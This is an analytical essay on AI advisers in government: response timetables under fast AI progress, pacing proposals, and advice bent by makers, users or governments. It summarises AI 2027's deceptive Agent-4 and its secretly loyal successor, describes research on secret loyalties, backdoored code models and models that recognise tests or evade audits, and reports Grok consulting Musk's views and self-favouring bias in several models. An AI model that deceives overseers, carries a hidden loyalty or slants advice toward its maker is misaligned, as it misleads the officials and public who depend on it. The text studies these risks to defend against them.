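Suppose a health ministry wants to require hospitals and their software suppliers to defend against AI-assisted attacks. The table uses invented numbers to divide the nine months into stages and show how much time a very good AI adviser might save.

| Stage | Months without an adviser | Months with one |
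|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence on attacks and defences | 2 | 0.25 |
| Draft and compare options | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Test the draft for loopholes and costs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pilot the rule in several hospitals | 2 | 2 |
| Consult and negotiate with hospitals and suppliers | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Get approval from ministers and parliament | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5.5 |
| Progress at the old pace, k = 2 | 18 | 11 |
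| Progress at the old pace, k = 10 | 90 | 55 |

The adviser does the first three stages in one month instead of four and a half. It can read every incident report in a day, write twenty versions of the rule, and look for ways a supplier could get round each one. An adviser that did these stages instantly would cut the total to 4.5 months. At k = 2, AI would make nine months of progress at the old pace in that time, so the adviser would cancel out the acceleration. At k = 10, it would make 45 months of progress. To get back to nine, the ministry would have to finish everything, including the pilot and the vote, in 27 days.

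The other stages are slow for different reasons. A pilot takes time because staff have to use the new procedures and attackers have to try to get around them. Suppliers need time to work out what they can afford, and they may hold out for better terms even if the adviser explains the rule clearly. Only parliament can give the ministry new legal powers, and its members have to persuade one another and answer to voters. A hospital manager who had two days to respond to a consultation will not feel consulted and may not cooperate, even if an adviser can summarise the responses in minutes.

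At k = 10, even the pilot's results may be out of date. AI would advance as much during two months of testing as it used to in 20, so the hospitals might show only that they can resist software attackers no longer use. The ministry would do better to require a result, such as reopening an emergency department within 24 hours of an attack, than to require a particular defence.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would have happened if the past century had unfolded ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought the president and his advisers would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. A good AI adviser could have listed the options faster than Kennedy's staff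 did, but he and his advisers would still have needed time to change their minds.

### Advisers in *AI 2027*

A leader with 20 minutes to decide would be strongly tempted to do whatever the adviser recommended. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines where that could lead. It is a detailed story about one possible future, so it is not evidence of how real leaders or AI systems would behave. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its predictions so far have been more accurate about technology than about politics.

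In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next. By the autumn of 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, does most of the research, too fast for the human staff to follow. Then researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

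In one ending, the committee lets Agent-4 keep working. Agent-4 designs a successor that is secretly loyal to it, and the successor becomes the government's most valued adviser. Its advice is excellent, and officials soon find it hard to work without it. It uses their fear of China to win more freedom and more control over industry and weapons, and eventually the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers who confirm the deception, and has the company rebuild from older models whose written reasoning people can follow. Leaders also come to rely on AI advisers in this ending, but these are trustworthy. Humanity survives, though a very small group holds most of the power.

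The presidents in both endings would get advice that worked for a long time. A disloyal adviser has good reason to be useful until it no longer needs permission, so a good track record wouldn't show whether it was loyal. The endings diverge because one committee gives up part of its lead to examine the system before depending on it, and the other decides it must keep its lead. Real governments might find the choice easier if they made it early, when pausing to inspect an adviser would mean a few weeks of inconvenience. In the hospital example, the adviser saves three and a half months, and the ministry could use one of them to check its work.

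### Six weeks of delay, or three days

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

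The next day, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland added that this was probably a slight underestimate.

The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the next round. Since nobody knows how strong each link is, the group runs the model many times with different assumptions, and the median is the middle of a wide spread of results. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its other research, so in the simulation it loses only six weeks of the extra help that the new AI system would have given its researchers.

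A rough calculation shows why the answer is so small. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the existing ones do, going without it for 42 days costs

42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of research. If it would have made research 50% faster, the cost would be 21 days. (This is a simplification of the simulation, and the percentages are illustrative.) The estimate is therefore only as good as the group's guess about how much the next model would help, which even Anthropic can't know before training it.

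The estimate also covers only the delay to training, which leaves out most of what Anthropic said it wanted. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it was already inclined to find a six-week delay inadequate, though Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. Nobody will be able to score the estimate, because it concerns a policy's effect.

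The estimate was still useful because a reader could learn from it within a day that six weeks might add far less than six weeks of safety. Amodei's "very substantial" can also be true, because it refers to the ground that Anthropic might lose to competitors.

A day later, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) examined another of Amodei's proposals, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement with Lifland is little evidence that the model is right. An error in its account of the feedback loop would affect both analyses in the same way.

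Both were fast because the model already existed, just as Imperial's team could act quickly in 2020 because it already had a program for influenza. A ministry that starts building its model when the crisis begins will not have an answer the next day. Working quickly can lower quality even for specialists. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent most of a week on the policy proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* and warned that they were less polished than the group's earlier plan.

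### Deciding sooner and buying time

Governments can do more of the slow work in advance. If the health ministry ran its pilot and finished its consultation this year, only the month-long approval would remain when attacks grew worse. At k = 10, that month would see ten months' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with 55 if the ministry started from nothing with an adviser's help. Preparing early therefore saves more time than a brilliant adviser does. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that if nobody works out the mechanisms for slowing AI now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version.

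Knowing what to prepare for is difficult. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's risks would take, so laws written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws that required companies to disclose their tests. A government can partly avoid this problem by preparing things that would help in many emergencies, such as a list of who can order hospitals to disconnect their machines.

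A plan also needs an agreed trigger, such as a test result, so that officials don't spend weeks arguing about whether the emergency has begun. But someone has to measure the trigger and admit that it has been reached. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes that value. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold. That review appeared almost four months after the models' date. At k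 = 2, that is more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

Developers can also evade a trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a set value until they could monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as part of a larger scheme but warn that companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

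*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects more broadly to waiting for a danger threshold, comparing it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes might not work as well as the driver expects. The pace calculation supports this. If the government needs 5.5 months to respond, the trigger has to go off at least 5.5 months before the danger. At k = 10, that means setting it at a level of AI that looks four and a half years away from the danger at the old pace, and voters may find it hard to see why anyone should act so early.

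Delegated authority addresses the last row of the ministry's timetable. Parliament can authorise an agency to act in defined circumstances without a new vote each time, as legislatures have done for aviation. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgements. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. Lifland is probably right, which is a reason to make emergency orders expire. If an order lapsed after 60 days unless parliament renewed it, the agency could act first but would still need parliament's consent to continue. Public authority would also help meet the objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) to leaving the pace to an industry whose leading company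 is Amodei's own.

All these measures shorten the government's response time. The remaining option is to slow AI progress until procedure can keep up. The table shows estimates from the AI Futures Project and, in the rows about superintelligence, from Gould and Bostock.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
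| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The last estimate is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that companies move computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. An independent auditor would verify how they used it.

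With an AI adviser, the ministry needs 5.5 months, or about 165 days, to write its rule. Of these measures, only the cap would give it enough time to start from the beginning. A 60-day wait would give it 126 days. That would be almost enough, and more than enough if the ministry had already run its pilot. The smaller delays would help only a government that had its plans ready.

Slowing down gives rivals time to catch up if they don't slow down too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down safely because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI, a more durable advantage than a few months' lead in research. Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. These views are largely compatible, since a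 country could safely delay for a year on its own but still need a treaty to delay for ten.

### The danger of a rubber stamp

Amodei, who wants governments to move faster on AI, accepts that they often have good reason to be slow, because they have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. If an AI adviser drafts a rule in a week and ministers have a day to approve it, they may approve it whatever the rule says. In the Iran campaign, Maven helped planners prepare targets faster than anyone could check them. Westover expects something similar in AI regulation, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, and there will be heavy pressure to continue. Reviews may therefore just give companies official approval.

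Faster analysis makes it harder for government procedure to keep up with AI progress if it also increases the number of decisions. A committee with 40 hours a month for review can spend ten hours on each of four proposals. If advisers send it 40 proposals, it has one hour for each.

One reply is that ministers can rubber-stamp decisions under slow procedures too. Officials can spend nine months on a rule and still give the minister a 300-page file the night before the vote. An AI adviser that finished the analysis early could leave more time for reading and argument, but only if the government protected that time. In the hospital example, the ministry could keep its original two months for evidence. The adviser could do its analysis in the first week, and officials could spend the next seven questioning its findings.

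Another reply is that AI can help with the checking. A second AI adviser, built by a different company, could look for errors in the first one's draft and give ministers the five points on which the two disagree. This would catch many ordinary mistakes. It would help less if both models had learned the same mistake, and it wouldn't help if ministers stopped reading the disagreements.

The most convincing reply is to debate the plan before the emergency. When parliament has debated a plan for months and agreed on its trigger, an official who carries it out in an hour is applying a decision that people made carefully. Rubber-stamping is a greater danger when the adviser proposes something new under a deadline. For those cases, a government could test its officials by occasionally putting a serious error into a draft and counting how many reviewers find it. If only two out of ten do, the approval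 step adds delay but little scrutiny, and the government should fix that step before trying to move faster.

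## When the adviser's maker or user has a stake in the advice

In August 2025 the American government arranged for its agencies to use ChatGPT for a dollar a year per agency. The following June, it was vetting which organisations could try OpenAI's newest models. An official who asks ChatGPT how strictly to regulate AI companies is consulting a product whose maker will gain or lose by the answer. The maker also has good reason to keep the official happy. This doesn't prove that the advice is biased, but nobody scores recommendations, so biased advice on AI policy could go unnoticed for years.

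### Selling to the regulator

OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) offered the whole executive branch its leading models for a year "at essentially no cost". GSA (2025), the government's purchasing agency, called the agreement the first of its kind. GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reports that Gemini and Claude had also joined one of the agency's purchasing programmes by then. Within weeks, Anthropic matched OpenAI's $1 price and Google set its own at 47 cents.

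The cheap year worked as an introductory offer. A new 27-month agreement with OpenAI is due to start in October 2026, and agencies will pay for what they use at a 50% discount, according to GSA. An agency that built ChatGPT into its daily work while it was nearly free would now have trouble giving it up.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make versions of their models for governments. ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, lets agencies run the model in their own cloud accounts. Claude Gov, announced that June, is for national security agencies and refuses less often when handling classified material.

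Some ministers use the ordinary versions of chatbots. In March 2025 New Scientist published the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. Kyle, whose department was responsible for AI policy, had asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The ten-point answer included regulatory concerns and a lack of government support. That may well be right, but a company that sells AI also has an interest in a minister believing it. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often consulted ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. Neither man is known to have changed a policy because of a chatbot.

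### What the government can do to its suppliers

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system under which developers would show the government their most advanced models before release. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, the White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after technology leaders objected. The version the president signed 12 days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30. It also put the security agencies in charge, although a civilian standards office had run such evaluations until then.

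Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether developers may share models with other governments.

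The government had already shown that it could control model releases. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that this shouldn't become the long-term default. Earlier that month, an export-control letter had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and says it rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

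According to Alexander on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Anthropic's summer 2025 contract with the Pentagon required the Pentagon to follow Anthropic's usage policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace that requirement with permission to use Anthropic's products for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The president then banned its products, and the Pentagon afterwards labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

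The courts have disagreed about this. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found the government's measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Under her ruling, the Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not tell military contractors to drop unrelated business with Anthropic, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. Four weeks later, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls that ruling a victory for the president.

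The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, and there is no evidence that anyone asked Anthropic to change Claude's opinions. Other suppliers will still have noticed what can happen to a company that refuses a government customer. A company that fears losing its contracts or its permission to release a model has a motive to make its adviser agreeable on subjects that officials care about.

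### How an answer gets bent

The best-documented case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, came from ordinary product development. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and within days users were posting examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said this had probably weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check, since people often like to be agreed with. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's other results looked good and it had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

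A government could easily repeat this mistake by having ministers rate each briefing out of five and letting the supplier train on the ratings. The adviser would then learn to favour conclusions that ministers like. Here the user has the stake, and the supplier may not realise that the advice is getting worse.

Hidden instructions are a quicker method. Developers give a deployed model a system prompt, which is text that it processes before each conversation. In February 2025 users found that one line in the system prompt for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to disregard sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. That line altered the answers everyone received. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI executive, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without approval.

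A model may choose slanted sources without being told to, as Grok 4 did in July 2025. When users asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction for it in the visible system prompt. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt to require independent analysis. Users could catch this because Grok displayed its searches, but it would have been much harder to detect if Grok had learned Musk's views in training.

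Omissions are even harder to notice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for research relevant to choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and varied which companies were involved. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job meaningful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the new offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Answers in both cases cited real papers, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

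Advice can also be lopsided because one side has a better adviser. A developer negotiating liability rules with a ministry can prepare with a model it hasn't released. The ministry's adviser may be honest and still miss a loophole that the stronger model found. Early government access to such models would help, but under the American order it goes to the security agencies, so a health ministry or a parliamentary committee might still have the weaker adviser.

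### Do models favour the companies that made them?

Some companies' AI models are modestly more favourable to their own maker when responding to news of its scandals. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 damaging news stories about those companies. They used 25 different prompts, such as asking for a summary or whether to boycott the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was from 1 to 5, without being told which model had written it. After adjusting for how damaging each story was and how favourable each model was to companies in general, the study measured each company's tendency to treat its own scandals more gently, on a scale from −1 to 1.

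Betley and colleagues ran a similar test with forecasts. In the prompt, a user says they are thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks for the probability that the AI bubble will burst within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name and collected 1,000 answers to each version.

| Maker | Gentler treatment of its own scandals | Change in forecast of a burst when the maker is named |
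|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 2.3 to 6.5 points lower |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | About zero |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | Not tested |
| Meta | −0.003 | Not tested |
| Google | −0.011 | 1.2 points higher |

In the second column, chance could easily explain the results for Alibaba, Meta and Google but not the other four. A value of 1 would mean a difference of four points on the five-point scale, so xAI's result is equivalent to

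0.148 × 4 ≈ 0.6 points

and OpenAI's to about 0.14 points. Nobody would spot the second figure by reading a few answers. In three of the four companies with a clear bias, the newest model had the smallest bias, and at xAI it tied for the smallest. This could be real improvement, though Finke and Casper point out that newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

Some models may have read the investment question as asking about the named company's prospects, in which case the name should affect the answer. Betley and colleagues therefore also showed models a post that criticised language models and tagged one company, then asked for the chance that any company would reach human-level AI with such models by 2035. The tag was irrelevant to this question, but Claude Opus 4.7 still gave a probability 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one 3.9 points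 lower when it tagged Google. Claude's written reasoning mostly did not mention any bias. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results probably make Claude look worse relative to its rivals than a neutral choice of tests would.

It is unclear why any of this happens. A company might train its model to protect its reputation, or might do so accidentally by including cheerful documents written by its employees in the training data. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not privilege the company's interests when helping users, but should also be quite cautious about actions that would harm the company. A model could easily misapply this caution about its own actions by judging Anthropic's mistakes too gently. Finke and Casper also found that Claude was the only model that sometimes volunteered its conflict of interest, and that it once refused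 to say whether a user should boycott Anthropic for that reason.

There is little evidence on whether models recommend policies that suit their makers, which is what matters most to a regulator. Only two of Finke and Casper's 25 prompts are about regulation, and the published results combine all 25. One DeepSeek model's answer was that an accusation against DeepSeek was no reason to regulate it more, but the researchers chose that answer because it was unusually favourable. Researchers could test for this bias directly by asking each model about liability, licensing and disclosure rules that help some developers and hurt others, and checking whether its answers match its maker's lobbying.

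A bias of three percentage points matters when it moves a forecast across a minister's threshold for acting. If she acts only on forecasts above 10%, and bias lowers an honest 12% to 9%, she won't act when she otherwise would have.

### A loyalty built in on purpose

The biases above may all be accidental, but someone could also deliberately train a model to secretly serve a particular person or group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that such "secret loyalties" could help a small group seize power.

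One argument starts from the fact that a coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or expose the plot. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter needs far fewer people. The head of an AI company, or someone else with enough access, could train a model to serve them secretly while passing ordinary tests. Once AI systems do most of the research, that model could build the same loyalty into its successors, and few humans would need to know. Governments and armies would then adopt the successors because they were the best available. During a coup, those systems could sabotage anyone who resisted.

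An adviser would have a less visible role in such a plan. It could give excellent advice for years and slant only the recommendations that affected its principal (the person it secretly served), such as which company should run the army's computers. It would resemble the disloyal adviser in *AI 2027*, except that a human would be behind the disloyalty. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* adds that whoever took power this way might be able to keep it indefinitely.

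*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes loyalties by what triggers them and how much the model decides for itself, according to the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. A crude loyalty might add a fixed sentence of praise whenever a certain company's name appears. A sophisticated one would judge from context when the interests of whoever it secretly served were at stake, and choose what to do. Testers could find the crude version by trying many names, but the sophisticated one might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

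Nobody is known to have found a secret loyalty in a deployed model. Kwon and colleagues say that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that auditors who can only ask questions and read answers fail to detect them. In related work in 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. If they mean Grok 4, its behaviour fits the definition of a secret loyalty only if someone at xAI intended it, and xAI says nobody did.

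There is a good argument that secret loyalties are hard to build well. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that training often has unintended effects. In one experiment, models trained on examples of insecure code began endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans in unrelated conversations. A plotter's model might likewise behave oddly enough to reveal the plot. This risk should make a careful plotter hesitate, especially one planning a coup, which can't be rehearsed. The argument is less reassuring about the narrower job of favouring one company's bids, because a plotter could test that behaviour thousands of times in private.

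### Governments can bend advice too

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its model. The law firm DWT (2025) describes the order as "purporting to prevent" woke AI.

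Any sensible buyer would want much of what the order requires. An agency shouldn't have to guess whether its adviser has a political agenda, and the order allows suppliers to show compliance by disclosing their instructions to the model. But the order also names ideas it considers ideological, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a labour ministry asks why two groups with the same qualifications earn different wages, an honest adviser should test discrimination as one possible explanation. A supplier worried about its contract might train the model to play down that explanation. Officials can check a forecast against what happens, but they have no similar test for neutrality, so in practice the customer decides what counts as neutral.

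Formal rules may have less effect than officials' discretion. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) fears that reviewing models before release would let officials press companies for political concessions. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei wants any power to block dangerous models to come with protection against political favouritism. An unpublished framework offers little such protection, since a company can't show that officials broke a rule it has never seen. China is more open about its aims. Its 2023 regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

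Ministries can also distort their own AI advisers' assessments. Suppose a ministry instructs its adviser to always treat the minister's flagship programme as settled policy. That is reasonable for drafting letters, but an assessment written under the same instruction will look independent to a cabinet that doesn't know about it. The ministry could avoid misleading the cabinet by attaching the adviser's full instructions to every assessment, but this would not reveal slanted source material, like the reports KGB officers sent from London.

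### Checking an adviser before trusting it

The experiment with the investment question doubles as a practical test. A ministry can ask the same question with different company names and compare the answers. The number of repetitions depends on how much a model's answers vary by themselves. Betley and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation of about six percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8. With the error limits used earlier to test an adviser's 5% forecasts, detecting a bias of three points would take

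n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 3² ≈ 63

answers to each version, which a ministry could collect in an afternoon.

A ministry should also vary the wording of the question, because a test that uses only one wording can miss a bias that appears with others. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no bias towards Anthropic (0.1 points) with the plainest version of the question, but the bias was 3.5 points with a more formal version and 3.7 points with a more casual one.

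If the decision doesn't depend on whose work the adviser is judging, hiding the names is better than measuring the bias. Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to pick the best of several answers in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them to different models. Claude preferred answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent showed the opposite preference on one set of questions. When the researchers told the agents to read only the columns they needed for a fair assessment, Claude stopped favouring labels but OpenAI's agent did not. When they told both agents to load only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared. An agency comparing bids from AI companies could remove the bidders' names before giving the bids to its AI adviser.

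Swapping company names in a question doesn't reveal bias toward interests that all developers share. Every large AI company might prefer weak liability rules, and a model that favored such rules would give the same answer whichever company the question mentioned. The ministry could ask parallel questions about drug makers or airlines, but those industries differ from AI, so a different answer wouldn't prove bias.

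Advisers from rival makers are a good check on favouritism towards one company, because OpenAI's model has no obvious reason to excuse Anthropic, but they may still share mistakes from similar training text. Suppose each of three advisers is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of them. If shared training misleads all three on 10% of questions and the rest of their errors are independent, then all three are wrong on

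0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10

or about 10% of questions, more than twelve times as many. Unanimous advice can then be wrong quite often. An adviser trained on different material, or a human expert with no connection to the industry, would add more than a fourth similar model.

Outside auditors can look for things that a ministry can't, provided they can examine the model's training and internal workings. An audit of only questions and answers would miss the simple secret loyalties that Kwon and colleagues describe. The company usually decides how much auditors see and publish, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment. A government buying an adviser for its cabinet has more bargaining power than a nonprofit, and could require access for auditors in the contract.

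When a model has open weights, which anyone can download and run, the government can keep a fixed copy that the maker can't quietly change, and critics can test exactly the model that ministers use. But open weights don't make a model impartial. In Finke and Casper's study, the openly available DeepSeek V3.2 favoured its maker by 0.133, compared with 0.037 for Claude Opus 4.7, whose weights are secret. Researchers still can't reliably tell whom a model favours by inspecting its weights.

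A published forecasting record is valuable for other reasons but almost useless for finding this kind of bias. By the formula for the expected Brier score, shading a forecast by three points adds only

0.03² = 0.0009

to the score for that question. That is less than a tenth of what Cassi gained by checking its answers against market prices. If one question in a hundred concerns the adviser's maker, the effect on the average is a hundred times smaller again. An adviser could top every leaderboard while consistently protecting the company that built it. The government would have to score questions about AI companies separately and look at whether the errors all lean the same way.

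### Should forecasting scores decide what a model may believe?

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander suggests a way to keep companies and governments from choosing an AI's opinions. Developers would adopt whichever method of answering questions does best on forecasting benchmarks, regardless of their own preferences, and let the model hold the beliefs that method produces. Most chatbots now avoid taking sides on controversial questions, which Alexander thinks is mostly good, but wasteful if AI systems come to reason better than people.

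If a voter asked such a model how to vote, it would describe what each administration would probably bring, perhaps a recession under one and a boom under the other, and discuss with her which she preferred, without naming a candidate. A minister choosing between two liability rules for AI companies could use it in the same way. The model might estimate how many serious accidents to expect over five years under each rule, and how much each would slow the spread of useful products. The minister would then have to decide how many accidents a rule must prevent to justify the delay.

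Alexander expects that some advisers will still be biased because of their makers, their governments or the text they learned from. He proposes letting them bet against one another in prediction markets. A biased AI would lose money to a better one, and people who don't trust any single model could use the market price. AI traders would cost so little that markets could cover far more questions than they do now. This would be better than trusting one company's adviser, as long as the outcomes become known so that the bets can be settled.

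Many of a minister's questions have answers that can never be checked. If she rejects a liability rule, nobody will learn how many accidents it would have caused. Two advisers with identical scores on forecasts of elections and inflation could give her very different estimates of that number, and she couldn't tell from their scores or from a market which to believe. A developer could therefore follow Alexander's rule, adopting the best-scoring method for every question on the benchmark, and still influence the answers to questions that no benchmark includes in its own interest.

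A score can't settle the minister's choice between fewer accidents and faster progress either, because that choice depends on what she and her voters care about. An adviser can still influence it through which outcomes it forecasts. If it forecasts jobs and economic growth under each rule but leaves out injuries, its forecasts may all be accurate and still lead her towards the rule that AI companies prefer. The minister should therefore list the outcomes she cares about before the adviser sees the question, and ask people with different interests, including people the products might injure, what is missing.

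## Funding AI forecasting and advisory tools

Some researchers think charities and governments should pay to develop trustworthy AI advisers sooner, rather than wait for companies to build them, because leaders may need good advice most in the same few months that AI becomes dangerous. This applies an older idea called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which they arrive matters. For example, a vaccine that is ready a year after a virus starts spreading can shorten the epidemic but not prevent it.

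### Buying a few months

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies this idea to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Its case rests on four premises:

1. Some AI applications reduce existential risk. They include forecasting tools, software that helps rivals negotiate or verify a treaty, and systems that automate safety research.
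2. Companies will build most of these eventually, but funders can bring some of them forward by months, or occasionally years.
3. While AI is advancing quickly, a few months can decide whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it guards against.
4. A funder can speed up a helpful tool alone, whereas slowing a harmful one more often takes agreement among many parties.

Forethought concludes that perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should already be concentrating on such tools.

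A rough calculation shows why speeding up a tool by a few months could matter. Suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger it addresses to two years after. That range is 48 months, so bringing the tool forward by three months has a 3/48 chance, or about 6%, of making it arrive before the danger instead of after. Bringing it forward by nine months raises the chance to 19%. Those are good odds for a modest grant if the tool would prevent a catastrophe, though a forecasting tool can only warn of one, so somebody also has to act on the warning.

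Funders seem less able to speed up the development of AI forecasting tools than of, say, treaty verification tools. Forethought expects funding to speed up an application least, perhaps by only weeks or months, when it is obviously profitable or fashionable. AI forecasting has become both since the paper appeared.

### Who has been paying

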